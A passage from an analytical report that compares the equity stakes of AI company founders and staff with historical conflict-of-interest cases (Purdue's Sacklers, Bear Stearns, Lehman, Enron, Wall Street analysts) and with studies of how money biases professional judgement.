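The withdrawals are better evidence of how owners behave once they see trouble coming. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Supreme Court in 2024 that the Sackler family began a "milking program" because they feared the lawsuits would eventually reach them. On that account, they understood the legal danger and acted to protect their money from it. Each withdrawal left them with less to lose if Purdue failed.

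The family may not keep much of the money. They offered to pay up to $6 billion in return for immunity from opioid lawsuits. That would have taken nearly all of the $6.4 billion, but not what they had earned by investing it. The Supreme Court blocked the deal because it protected family members who had not filed for bankruptcy. The family agreed to a larger settlement in 2025.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

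The investment bank Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that September. Both had invested heavily in securities backed by loans such as mortgages. Several commentators argued that pay could not explain the banks' risk-taking, because their leaders had lost fortunes too. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, held shares worth $963 million at their peak and sold them for $61 million. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, lost $931 million from the peak value of his shares.

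*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) used the banks' filings to add up how much each bank's top five executives had already taken out.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Stock left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
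| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Cayne's total was $388 million and Fuld's was $523 million. Shareholders who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. The estimates are conservative because Bebchuk and colleagues counted an executive's pay as zero in years when the bank didn't have to disclose it.

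The executives could keep money earned from short-term results. Their boards awarded bonuses for record profits, and the executives did not have to repay the bonuses when the profits vanished. The banks made executives wait five years before selling most stock awards, but these executives had worked there so long that an old award became available every year. Both teams sold some stock in each year of the period. Both also sold more shares before the year of the collapse than they still held when that year began, not counting one member of each team who had left by 2008.

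An executive can have a financial reason to risk a disaster that would cost them $900 million. Suppose a strategy brings them an extra $50 million a year in bonuses and share sales, but carries a 5% chance each year of wiping out $900 million of their stock. The expected loss is $45 million a year, so the executive comes out ahead on average.

Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the incentives were bad, but leave open whether they affected any decision. They point out that the executives wouldn't have kept so many shares in 2007 if they had foreseen the collapse, and that someone who sees no danger takes the same risks whatever the pay. This case has the best financial records in the table, but some of the weakest evidence that money changed anyone's judgement.

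### Enron's executives

Enron, an energy company in Texas, hid debts and inflated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2006 a jury convicted its chairman, Kenneth Lay, and its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, of fraud. A judge later voided Lay's conviction because Lay had died before he could appeal.

Pay for Enron's 200 best-paid employees rose from $193 million in 1998 to $402 million in 1999 and $1.42 billion in 2000, shortly before the company collapsed, according to Senate testimony by the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (2003). The 2000 total averaged $7 million each and exceeded the $979 million profit Enron reported for that year. Three people received more than $100 million. BBC News gives $168 million for Kenneth Lay and $139 million for Jeffrey Skilling.

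Three-quarters of the money in 2000 came from stock options, and the top executives strongly influenced the reported profits that supported Enron's share price. They could therefore raise the value of their own options by exaggerating profits before anyone found out. Most of the 200 faced no charges, so the $1.42 billion shows how much Enron's leading staff depended on the share price, rather than how much anyone earned by lying.

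Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, gained directly from the deals that made the accounts misleading, whereas Lay and Skilling profited through the share price. According to CBS News, prosecutors alleged that Fastow set up partnerships that hid Enron's debts and used them to skim off millions of dollars for himself, his family and his friends. He pleaded guilty in 2004.

The Joint Committee on Taxation found no sign that the pay committee of Enron's board had ever rejected a special arrangement for an executive. A former chairman of the pay committee couldn't remember awarding someone a one-eighth share in a jet. Lay borrowed more than $106 million from the company between 1997 and 2001 on an unsecured line of credit. In the weeks before the bankruptcy, Enron paid certain employees $53 million of their deferred pay early and set up about $105 million in special bonuses for key traders and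 other staff.

### Two Wall Street analysts

A stock analyst at an investment bank publishes research to advise investors on which shares to buy. The bank also earns fees from some of the companies the analyst writes about, for example by running their share sales. It can lose that business if the analyst writes a negative report.

Jack Grubman covered telecom companies for Salomon Smith Barney, which belonged to Citigroup. The *Complaint* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed against him puts his pay at more than $67.5 million between 1999 and August 2002, including a severance package of about $19.5 million. It also gives the banking fees that Salomon earned from companies he covered, and the ratio of his pay to those fees was steady.

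| Year | Banking fees | Grubman's pay | Pay as a share of fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $359 million | $22 million | 6.1% |
| 2000 | $331 million | $20.2 million | 6.1% |
| 2001 | $101 million | $6.5 million | 6.4% |

Three years are too few to prove that Salomon set Grubman's pay this way, and both columns would have fallen in 2001 anyway as the telecom boom ended. But his pay clearly didn't follow the quality of his advice to ordinary investors. Salomon's retail brokers, who sold shares to the public, ranked him last among the bank's analysts in 2000, while its investment bankers ranked him first. He wrote that he never worried much about such reviews, and mentioned the $300 million in trading commissions and $400 million in banking revenue he brought in.

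On February 21, 2001, Grubman published a note advising investors to buy Focal Communications at $15.50 a share, with a target price of $30. That same day, he called Focal a "pig" in an email and said it should be rated "underperform", the second lowest of five ratings. Salomon had earned $11.8 million in fees from Focal, so at 6% the company had been worth about $700,000 to Grubman.

In April 2001, after another telecom company went bankrupt, Grubman wanted to downgrade six companies, including Focal. Investment bankers objected. For another two to six months, depending on the company, he kept telling investors to buy the shares. In May he wrote to a colleague that "we support our banking clients too well and for too long".

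Grubman also had a personal motive that a count of his pay would miss. In November 1999 he raised his rating of the phone company AT&T from "neutral" to "buy" after Citigroup's co-chief executive, Sanford Weill, asked him to take a fresh look at the company. Grubman had asked Weill to help get his children into a selective New York preschool. He later said privately that he had changed the rating to get them in, and Citigroup pledged $1 million to the school.

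Henry Blodget, who covered internet companies for Merrill Lynch, reportedly received more than $5 million in 2000, about $12 million in 2001 and another $2 million on leaving, according to an investors' lawsuit, the *Consolidated and Amended Class Action Complaint*. In Investment Executive's *Exiting Merrill analyst faces investigation*, people on Wall Street also put his pay for 2000 above $5 million, but his severance at $5 million. The SEC's *Complaint* against him doesn't state his pay. Banking revenue counted towards his team's pay, and he estimated that the team had worked on deals that brought Merrill about $115 million between December 1999 and November 2000.

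The best evidence against Blodget concerns GoTo.com, an internet advertising company. When Merrill began publishing research on GoTo in January 2001, a client asked him what was interesting about it apart from the banking fees. He replied, "nothin". On May 6 he told a client that the share price had risen too far. Later that month his team's reports still recommended the shares, while Merrill hoped to run a share sale for GoTo. On May 25 GoTo told Merrill that it was leaning towards another bank. Within hours one of Blodget's colleagues had drafted a downgrade, which Blodget approved enthusiastically.

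A junior analyst on Blodget's team complained to him in November 2000 that "we are losing people money and I don't like it", and argued for a lower rating than he had suggested.

In all these exchanges, the analysts' private opinions remained quite negative. The pressure changed what they published, but there is little sign that it changed what they believed. The cases are therefore less relevant to whether stock distorts what AI staff believe. They are closer to the case of an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but tells the public it is safe.

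Regulators are also much more likely to catch deliberate deceit than sincere wishful thinking. An analyst who says one thing in public and another in an email leaves a contradiction that lawyers can find, but one who has talked himself into liking a bad company writes the same thing in both places. Cases that end in court therefore overrepresent deceit, and nobody knows by how much.

### What the 2003 settlement changed

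Regulators settled with Grubman, Blodget and ten Wall Street firms in April 2003. The SEC (2003) announced that Grubman would pay $15 million, less than a quarter of what he had received since 1999, and that Blodget would pay $4 million. Both accepted a permanent ban from the securities industry without admitting or denying the charges. The firms and the two men paid $894 million in penalties and repayment of profits, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2003).

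The settlement required Salomon to stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, even indirectly, and to keep bankers out of their evaluations, but it did not limit how much analysts could earn. Analysts could no longer help win banking clients, and the first page of each report had to disclose whether Salomon did or sought business with the company it covered. Regulators evidently thought the problem was the link between analysts' pay and their opinions. That link is much harder to break with shares, because a shareholder gains from whatever raises the company's value.

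Spindler (2005), in *Communication by Other Means*, accepts that some fraud occurred, including Grubman's AT&T upgrade, but questions whether analysts were fooling the market. The emails partly support him. Grubman wrote that every smart professional investor expected Focal's shares to become worthless, and Blodget's client plainly suspected that banking fees explained the research on GoTo. Ordinary investors were less able to see through the research. Hundreds of Salomon's retail salespeople wrote angry reviews of Grubman, and some described how much money their clients had lost by following his advice.

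### How banks paid less famous analysts

Grubman and Blodget were stars, so their pay is a poor guide to what ordinary analysts earned. *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses a leading bank's pay records from 1988 to 2005. In 2005 dollars, the median analyst there earned about $398,000 in 1994, $1.15 million in 2001 and $648,000 in 2005. Bonuses rose from 46% of total pay in 1990 to 84% in 2002.

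Analysts earned about 7% more for each $1 million of underwriting fees their bank received from the companies they covered. For the median analyst in 2001, that was worth about $80,000. Comparing each analyst's pay from year to year gave almost the same result, 6%, which suggests that the link didn't arise simply because banks gave their best-paid analysts the most lucrative companies. Analysts' pay had no measurable link to how accurately they forecast companies' earnings, although the least accurate were more likely to lose their jobs or move to less prestigious banks.

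The pay system did reward some honest work. Analysts whom professional investors voted among the best in their industry earned 61% more than their unrated colleagues, and those investors had strong reason to vote for useful research. An analyst at this bank therefore had financial reasons both to write honest research and to slant it. Groysberg and colleagues measured pay but not bias, so we can't tell from their data how many analysts slanted their research.

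### When the money goes to the employer

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate bonds backed by home loans, and could choose another agency if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave their top grade to many bonds that later collapsed. A US Senate investigation concluded in 2011 that competition for the banks' business had weakened the ratings.

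The analysts who assigned those ratings earned modest pay compared with the bankers whose bonds they rated, and the fees went to their employer. Managers who wanted to keep clients put pressure on them, and some analysts hoped the banks would hire them. Money can therefore distort a professional's judgement even when that person does not stand to gain a fortune. At an AI company, someone with little stock could face similar pressure from managers who want to release a model.

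Tobacco companies funded scientists through research grants, consulting fees and payments for legal work. Consulting fees went to the scientists themselves, while grants usually went to their universities and paid for laboratories, assistants and further research. A $500,000 grant might add nothing to a scientist's wealth, yet losing it could end their research. The companies could also get useful results without changing anyone's mind, by funding scientists who already doubted that smoking was so harmful or who studied other causes of cancer.

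In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major US cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, partly by paying for research designed to keep those dangers in doubt. Her ruling dealt with the companies' conduct, so it is better evidence of a corporate strategy than of how money affected any one scientist.

On April 14, 1994, the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Researchers inside the industry had concluded decades earlier that it was. The executives' pay and careers depended on cigarette sales, and admitting it was addictive could also have helped smokers who were suing their companies.

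It is hard to estimate how much each of the seven stood to gain. Most of them ran subsidiaries, so their parent companies did not always have to publish their pay, just as Alphabet does not always have to publish Demis Hassabis's. Andrew Tisch, who ran Lorillard, belonged to the family that controlled its parent company, so he probably had much more at stake than a hired manager did.

It is just as hard to prove what the seven tobacco executives believed. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but never charged them. An executive who says "I believe" something false has lied only if he knows better, and these executives had spent their careers among colleagues who said the same thing. They may have lied or persuaded themselves that it was true. The analysts' emails settled that question for Grubman and Blodget, but no comparable evidence has settled it for all seven executives.

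### Enron's staff and their pensions

Enron's ordinary employees also had a large stake in the company, and almost none of them could affect its value. Enron had encouraged all its staff to own shares, and many held them in their retirement accounts. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, 25,000 employees lost their jobs, along with $2 billion in pension savings and $1.2 billion in retirement funds. That averages about $128,000 each, though the losses were certainly uneven.

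Enron's share price fell from $90 in August 2000 to $20 on October 22, 2001, when the SEC announced its investigation, and $0.26 on November 30. Shares worth $100,000 at the peak were worth about $22,000 on October 22 and $289 on November 30.

These employees were wrong to trust Enron, but unlike Grubman, they gained nothing from their mistake. Anyone who had realised in 2000 that the accounts were misleading and sold their shares could have saved most of their retirement money. The Joint Committee on Taxation found that many lost almost everything because they believed executives who said until the very end that the share price would recover. Even some who doubted Enron could not sell the shares it had contributed to their accounts, because company rules barred many younger employees from doing so.

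Wishful thinking may have played a part, since it is painful to conclude that your employer is a fraud when your salary and pension both depend on it. But 59,000 stockholders, including many pension funds, also lost nearly all of their investment, and most of them had never worked at Enron. People who read false accounts often reach false conclusions, whether or not they own shares. Measuring how much the employees' stake added to the mistake would require comparing them with colleagues who heard the same assurances but had no savings in the company.

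## How do AI stakes compare with those cases on a common scale?

After adjusting for inflation, each Anthropic co-founder holds about 1.7 times what the whole Sackler family withdrew from Purdue, and tens of times what the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out of their banks. The gap is wider still for ordinary staff. But most of the AI money is still on paper, and an AI researcher usually has much less money depending on a single opinion than a star Wall Street analyst did.

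### Converting the amounts

The table below converts older amounts into 2026 dollars using the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U), the usual measure of US inflation. The approximate multipliers are 1.9 for 1999 to 2002, 1.8 for 2004, 1.7 for 2005, 1.6 for 2007 to January 2009, and 1.45 for the Sackler withdrawals of 2008 to 2016. The table also assumes a round $85,000 for median US household income. A 10% error in any of these figures would matter little, because most of the gaps are far larger.

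For example, Bear Stearns' top five executives took out $1,462 million in January 2009 dollars:

- Per person: $1,462 million ÷ 5 = $292 million
- In 2026 dollars: $292 million × 1.6 = $468 million
- In household incomes: $468 million ÷ $85,000 = about 5,500

Anthropic holdings are at the December 4 price, and OpenAI staff holdings are at the November 2026 valuation. All amounts are before tax.

| People | Per person, 2026 dollars | Median household incomes | Share of their wealth | People exposed | Did the money depend on a particular judgement? |
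|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders | $27 billion | 320,000 | Nearly all | 7 | Partly: major decisions move the share price |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | $20 billion to $30 billion | 240,000 to 350,000 | Up to 98% | 1 | Partly: major decisions affect the valuation |
| Sackler family | $16 billion for the whole family | 190,000 | Not known | One family | Partly: how to market OxyContin |
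| Sam Altman's Helion stake | $1.7 billion | 20,000 | About half | 1 | Partly: whether OpenAI buys from Helion |
| Bear Stearns' top executives | $468 million | 5,500 | Not known | 5 | Partly: how much risk to take |
| Lehman Brothers' top executives | $324 million | 3,800 | Not known | 5 | Partly: how much risk to take |
| Meta's best-paid AI recruits, as reported | $200 million to $300 million | 2,400 to 3,500 | Not known | A few | Rarely |
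| Jack Grubman, analyst | $128 million | 1,500 | Not known | 1 | Yes: ratings of banking clients |
| Anthropic staff, average | $59 million | 690 | Probably most | About 5,300 | Rarely |
| Henry Blodget, analyst | $32 million | 380 | Not known | 1 | Yes: ratings of banking clients |
| OpenAI staff, average | $23 million to $34 million | 270 to 400 | At least 85% in one known case | 4,000 to 6,000 | Rarely |
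| Enron's 200 best-paid, in 2000 | $13.5 million | 160 | Not known | 200 | Partly: what profits to report |
| Median analyst at a leading bank, in 2001 | $2 million | 23 | Not known | Not known | Partly: research helped win fees |
| Enron's ordinary staff | $240,000 lost | 3 | Much of their retirement savings | 25,000 | No |

Google DeepMind and xAI are missing because there is no reliable figure for what their average employee holds.

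The ranking depends heavily on which column is used to sort the table. Anthropic's founders come first by money per person, and therefore also when that money is measured in household incomes. They are about fifth by number of people, behind all the large groups of staff, while Enron's ordinary staff move from last to first. Grubman and Blodget come first by how closely the money followed particular judgements, and the AI companies' staff are at the bottom with Enron's staff.

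The share-of-wealth column is the hardest to rank because so little is public about the earlier cases. The evidence is fairly good for Dario Amodei. Fore put his net worth at about $21 billion when Anthropic traded at around $88 a share. His remaining shares were worth $20.9 billion at that price, nearly the whole estimate. A newly hired engineer can have almost as large a fraction of their wealth in the company, and so could an Enron clerk with a retirement account full of Enron stock. Sorting by this column would therefore put people with $27 billion next to people with $240,000.

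### Founders and owners

The Sackler family is the closest match for Anthropic's founders, since both owned a large part of a company whose product they also had to judge. Several relatives shared the $16 billion. If eight had split it equally, each would have received $2 billion, about one-thirteenth of what an Anthropic founder would have.

The comparison mixes money withdrawn with the market value of shares. The Sacklers withdrew their $16 billion over nine years, and that figure excludes the value of Purdue, which they still owned. A founder's $27 billion is the value of their shares at one day's price. At $73.85, the low AiSeek reports for the week after the IPO, those shares were worth about $17.5 billion, slightly more than the Sackler total.

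The founders' fortunes look less extreme when compared with those from earlier in American history. Amodei has compared the AI boom to the Gilded Age of the late 19th century. According to Fore, John D. Rockefeller's oil fortune peaked at about 2% of US economic output, equivalent to roughly $600 billion today. Each Anthropic founder's stake is about 0.09% of output, and the seven stakes together are about 0.6%. Elon Musk, with an estimated $900 billion, has passed Rockefeller on this measure, though much of his wealth comes from rockets, satellites and cars.

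### Chief executives

Amodei's stake is roughly 30 to 100 times what these earlier chief executives received. It is 32 times what Richard Fuld took out of Lehman Brothers and 44 times what James Cayne took out of Bear Stearns. It is about 85 times Kenneth Lay's pay at Enron in 2000 and about 100 times Jeffrey Skilling's, but the two Enron comparisons use only a single year of pay.

These ratios exaggerate the difference because they compare Amodei's unsold shares with money the others had mostly received in cash. Cayne's Bear Stearns shares were worth $963 million at their peak, or about $1.5 billion in 2026 dollars. Amodei's holding is about 18 times that. If he gives away 80% of it, the rest would be worth about 3.5 times Cayne's peak holding.

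The order reverses when comparing only the cash each person took out. Each Anthropic founder received about $280 million from selling shares in the IPO, less than half of what Cayne took out of Bear Stearns and a third of what Fuld took out of Lehman. If Anthropic collapsed tomorrow, its founders would have less than the two bankers kept after their banks failed, unless the founders have other wealth that isn't public.

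Altman's position is much closer to the precedents. His stake in Helion is worth slightly more than Cayne's Bear Stearns shares were at their peak. Like Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns, Altman can influence some of the decisions that affect the value of his stake, but he does so as the head of a Helion customer.

### Ordinary staff

Anthropic's average employee has about 240 times as much at stake as Enron's average employee lost. The ratio is about 60 if we use Anthropic's estimated median of $15 million instead. Both ratios are probably too high, because the Enron figure counts only lost retirement savings, and some employees also held Enron shares outside their retirement accounts. Still, the gap between AI companies and earlier cases seems much larger for staff than for chief executives.

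In yearly pay, however, Enron's 200 best-paid people averaged $13.5 million in 2000, nine times the $1.5 million of stock that OpenAI gave its average employee in 2025. Those 200 were a small elite in a company of tens of thousands, whereas OpenAI's figure is an average across the whole workforce. Awards as large as those at AI companies therefore have precedents among senior staff, but it is unusual for large holdings to extend so far down the organisation.

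### How many people have a large stake

Hill estimates that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees hold stakes worth more than $10 million at the IPO price, and that 598 hold more than $100 million. The earlier cases have no comparable numbers. Outside the Sackler family, they include about 14 identified people with $100 million or more in 2026 dollars: the ten bank executives, three people at Enron, and Grubman.

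Fore, citing the wealth-migration firm Henley & Partners, reports that only San Francisco and New York have more residents worth at least $100 million than Anthropic has employees worth that much. Most of these 598 employees probably joined early. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026). If all 598 had joined by then, well over half of its staff at that time are now worth at least $100 million.

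The number of people exposed matters because colleagues with different interests can catch a biased judgement. Salomon's retail brokers, for instance, objected to Grubman's advice because their clients were losing money on it. The brokers' pay and reputation didn't depend on Salomon's telecom banking fees.

If a company picks five employees at random to review a decision, and half its staff have no large stake, there is a 97% chance that at least one reviewer has none. At Anthropic, about 96% of staff have more than $1 million in equity, so the chance that at least one reviewer has $1 million or less is about 18%. Anthropic can still ask outsiders, but it can't easily find a financially neutral group among its own employees.

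A headcount also includes many stockholding employees, such as recruiters, accountants and salespeople, whose opinions about AI risk have little effect on the company. Deseret News (2007) described a Google masseuse who had retired after five years with options worth millions. Counting only the people who test models, decide on releases or speak for the company would give a much smaller number than 5,300, but no AI company publishes that count.

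### Earlier technology companies

Most people who got rich at earlier technology companies were never accused of distorted judgement. These companies are still useful for checking whether AI stakes are unusual or typical of successful start-ups.

A Wall Street Journal analysis found that OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025, $1.5 million per employee, was more than seven times Google's in 2003, the year before Google's IPO. OpenAI's average was also about 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public.

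Later reports disagree about whether these multiples account for inflation. NCEO says that the multiple of 34 is unadjusted and that OpenAI's figure is only 4.5 times Google's after adjusting for inflation, while TechSpot treats the multiple of seven as already adjusted. The Journal's article supports TechSpot. Two copies of it, in Low (2026), *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Tech Startup In History*, and Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, say that the compensation figures are in 2025 dollars, so both multiples are adjusted.

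NCEO's 4.5 probably comes from adjusting for inflation twice. Prices rose by about 75% between 2003 and 2025, and dividing a number between seven and eight by 1.75 gives 4.0 to 4.6.

A multiple of 34 implies that the 18 companies averaged about $44,000 of stock per employee. If Google was one of them, the other 17 averaged about $34,000, so Google was already far above its peers.

OpenAI's stock pay per employee was about seven times Google's, partly because its stock pay was a larger share of revenue and partly because it had more revenue per employee. According to The Decoder, stock pay came to 46.2% of revenue at OpenAI and 14.6% at Google, a ratio of 3.2. Revenue per employee accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.2. OpenAI's share was closer to that of the data company Palantir, which was 32.6% before its IPO. Facebook's was 5.9%.

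### Google's IPO and Anthropic's

Yearly stock pay leaves out later gains, so a comparison of holdings at the time of an IPO is more useful here. In 2004, Google's employees and consultants held 26.94 million options with an average exercise price of $5.21, according to the Mail & Guardian. The newspaper valued these at more than $1 million per person, but it assumed an IPO price of $121.50. Google actually sold its shares at $85, and Lorenzetti (2014) reports that it had 3,021 employees when it went public. The average was therefore:

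26.94 million × ($85 − $5.21) ÷ 3,021 = about $710,000, or $1.3 million in 2026 dollars.

| At the IPO price, in 2026 dollars | Google, 2004 | Anthropic, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder | $5.9 billion | $20 billion | 3.4 |
| Average employee's unexercised options and RSUs | $1.3 million | $43 million | 33 |
| Number of founders | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Number of employees | 3,021 | About 5,300 | 1.8 |

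Anthropic's founders were only 3.4 times as rich as Larry Page and Sergey Brin were at the same stage, while its average employee was 33 times as rich as Google's. Google was a much smaller company, but Page and Brin owned a much larger percentage of it. Lorenzetti writes that they still owned about 14% of Google between them ten years later, more than Anthropic's seven founders together own now.

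The ratio of 33 may be somewhat too high. Some of Google's options had exercise prices below 49 cents, so early employees could cheaply have turned theirs into shares before the IPO, and Google's figure leaves out those shares. Anthropic's figure also leaves out shares that staff already own, but these seem to be a small part of what its staff hold.

Google employees' options were worth $710,000 on average, so the claim in some accounts that the IPO made most of the staff millionaires is plausible only if many also owned shares or if the count uses later, higher prices. Nobody kept an official tally, but Deseret News reported an estimate in November 2007 that 1,000 people each had more than $5 million of Google stock, or about $8 million in 2026 dollars. So more than three years after its IPO, Google had perhaps a third as many people with over $8 million as Anthropic had with over $10 million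 on the day its shares were first sold.

Google is the best precedent for wealth spreading through a whole workforce. The sums at Anthropic are more than ten times larger, and they came within six years of the company's founding.

### How much money depended on one judgement

Stock analysts had far more money tied to particular opinions than AI researchers usually do. Credit-rating agencies, as the employers, collected the fees from particular deals. An AI researcher's equity depends on the whole company's value, which reflects thousands of people's work and investors' moods.

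The next table estimates how much each person had at stake in a single judgement. The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Judgement | Money at stake for that person, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|
| An Anthropic founder makes a decision that lowers the share price by 1% | $272 million |
| Altman steers a contract to Helion that pays it $100 million more than its electricity is worth | About $30 million |
| Grubman rates Focal Communications, given the banking fees it had already paid | $1.3 million |
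| A median analyst in 2001 helps win $1 million of underwriting fees | About $140,000 |
| An average Anthropic employee writes a critical report that lowers the share price by 0.01% | $5,900 |

Anthropic's founders still rank highest, but its average employee ranks far below Grubman, despite having nearly half as much money as he received in four years. A single report would have to lower Anthropic's share price by about 2.2%, cutting the company's value by around $47 billion, for that employee to lose $1.3 million.

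A few researchers may face a choice more like Grubman's. Suppose one of them runs the final safety test before a major release, and a bad result would delay the model and lower the share price by 1%. With average equity, that researcher would lose $590,000, less than half of what Focal had been worth to Grubman. An early hire whose stake was worth $260 million at the IPO price would lose about $3.6 million. An AI employee can therefore have more at stake in a single judgement than Grubman did, but only if they joined early and have unusual influence over a release.

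## Does a larger stake distort judgement more?

No study shows whether a $50 million stake distorts judgement more than a $5 million one. People's judgement can shift when very little money is involved, or just because they work for one side. Findings are mixed on how much difference extra money makes, and no experiment has tested sums close to those at stake at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Free meals and sponsored research

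Drug companies often buy doctors a meal while promoting a drug to them. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) studied 279,669 doctors with patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. It compared their 2013 prescriptions with 63,524 company payments linked to four promoted drugs. Meals made up 95% of these payments and were worth less than $20 on average.

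Doctors who received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often. In the table, an odds ratio of 2.18 means the odds of choosing the promoted drug over similar drugs were 2.18 times as high. The last column roughly converts these ratios into percentages, using the drug's average share as the starting point.

| Promoted drug | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Implied share after one meal |
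|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

A meal was therefore associated with about one or two extra prescriptions per hundred. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* (England and Daud, 2016) calls this a relatively small increase. Doctors who received more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the drug at even higher rates.

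This pattern may mean that bias grows with the sum, or that salespeople buy more and better meals for doctors who already like the drug. The payment data cover August to December, while the prescription data cover the whole year, so some prescriptions came before the meal. DeJong and colleagues say that they found an association, not a cause.

If the meals do change what doctors prescribe, personal gain is probably not the reason, because $20 means little to most doctors. Gratitude or the sales pitch would be a better explanation, and the effect of either wouldn't necessarily grow with the price of the meal.

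Companies also pay for much of the research on their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers by a network that assesses medical evidence, compared sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored ones were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

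In a Cochrane review, sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the slant may come from how researchers interpret their findings. The review rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. It does not compare large payments with small ones, so it can't show whether more money produces more bias.

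### Two sides of one lawsuit

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked 98 business students to negotiate a lawsuit in pairs, with one randomly chosen as plaintiff and the other as defendant. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000 over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge who had read those pages had awarded, and earned a reward if the guess was close.

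In the ordinary version of the experiment, students on the plaintiff's side guessed that the judge had awarded $21,783 more, on average, than students on the defendant's side did. The actual award was $30,560. The students' guesses favoured their own side even though they had reason to be accurate and gained nothing by exaggerating. AI employees likewise earn nothing on their stock by privately believing that AI is safe.

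Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. This reduced the gap to $4,676, which is small enough to be due to chance. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Just telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein concluded from a series of such experiments that people evaluate evidence selectively. They also found the bias outside the laboratory, in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

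The students in the lawsuit experiment played for points towards a course grade. Babcock and colleagues report similar results with cash in their earlier work, but they did not test whether larger rewards produced a larger gap.

### Auditors and paid advisers

Auditors check a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

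No money depended on the answers, so imagining who the client was seems to have made a difference on its own. However, the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the two groups. These auditors may also have been unusually careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form included "Auditor independence and bias".

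In another experiment, Moore and colleagues tested directly whether more money at stake produces more bias. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each of them, to negotiate the sale of a company. The advisers were paid in one of three ways:

- a flat $9
- $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favour
- $3 plus a bonus of up to $10 that the client could choose to give them afterwards.

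Each adviser then gave the experimenters a confidential estimate of the company's value and earned extra money if it was close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers had some idea that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated the effect. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

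How advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a better price, favoured their client. Pay did affect what advisers told their clients. Those hoping for a bonus were much less likely to endorse the client's valuation unchanged, and most of the changes they suggested made it more extreme.

With only about nine advisers on each side for each type of pay, the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect of money on private belief. Given how much their answers varied, the gap between the two sides would have had to be roughly $8 million wider under one type of pay than another to stand out from chance. The average gap was only $7.8 million, so even a doubling caused by money could have gone undetected. Each adviser also had little at stake, since a $10 million change in the price was worth only $5 to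 them.

Moore and colleagues suggest that money can even protect people's private beliefs. Someone who exaggerates for pay can tell themselves they did it for the money and keep their real opinion. Without that excuse, they may come to believe the exaggeration. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, students paid $1 to tell someone that a dull task was fun later rated it as more enjoyable than students paid $20 did.

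This may not help people who own stock. Nobody pays an AI researcher a set fee for each optimistic statement, so the researcher can't easily separate what they say for money from what they believe. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual version of this "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

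In a further experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman paid every adviser a flat $9, but sellers' advisers still valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' advisers at $11.3 million. So an AI company's researchers might still favour their employer even if it took away their stock.

### Voters who received shares

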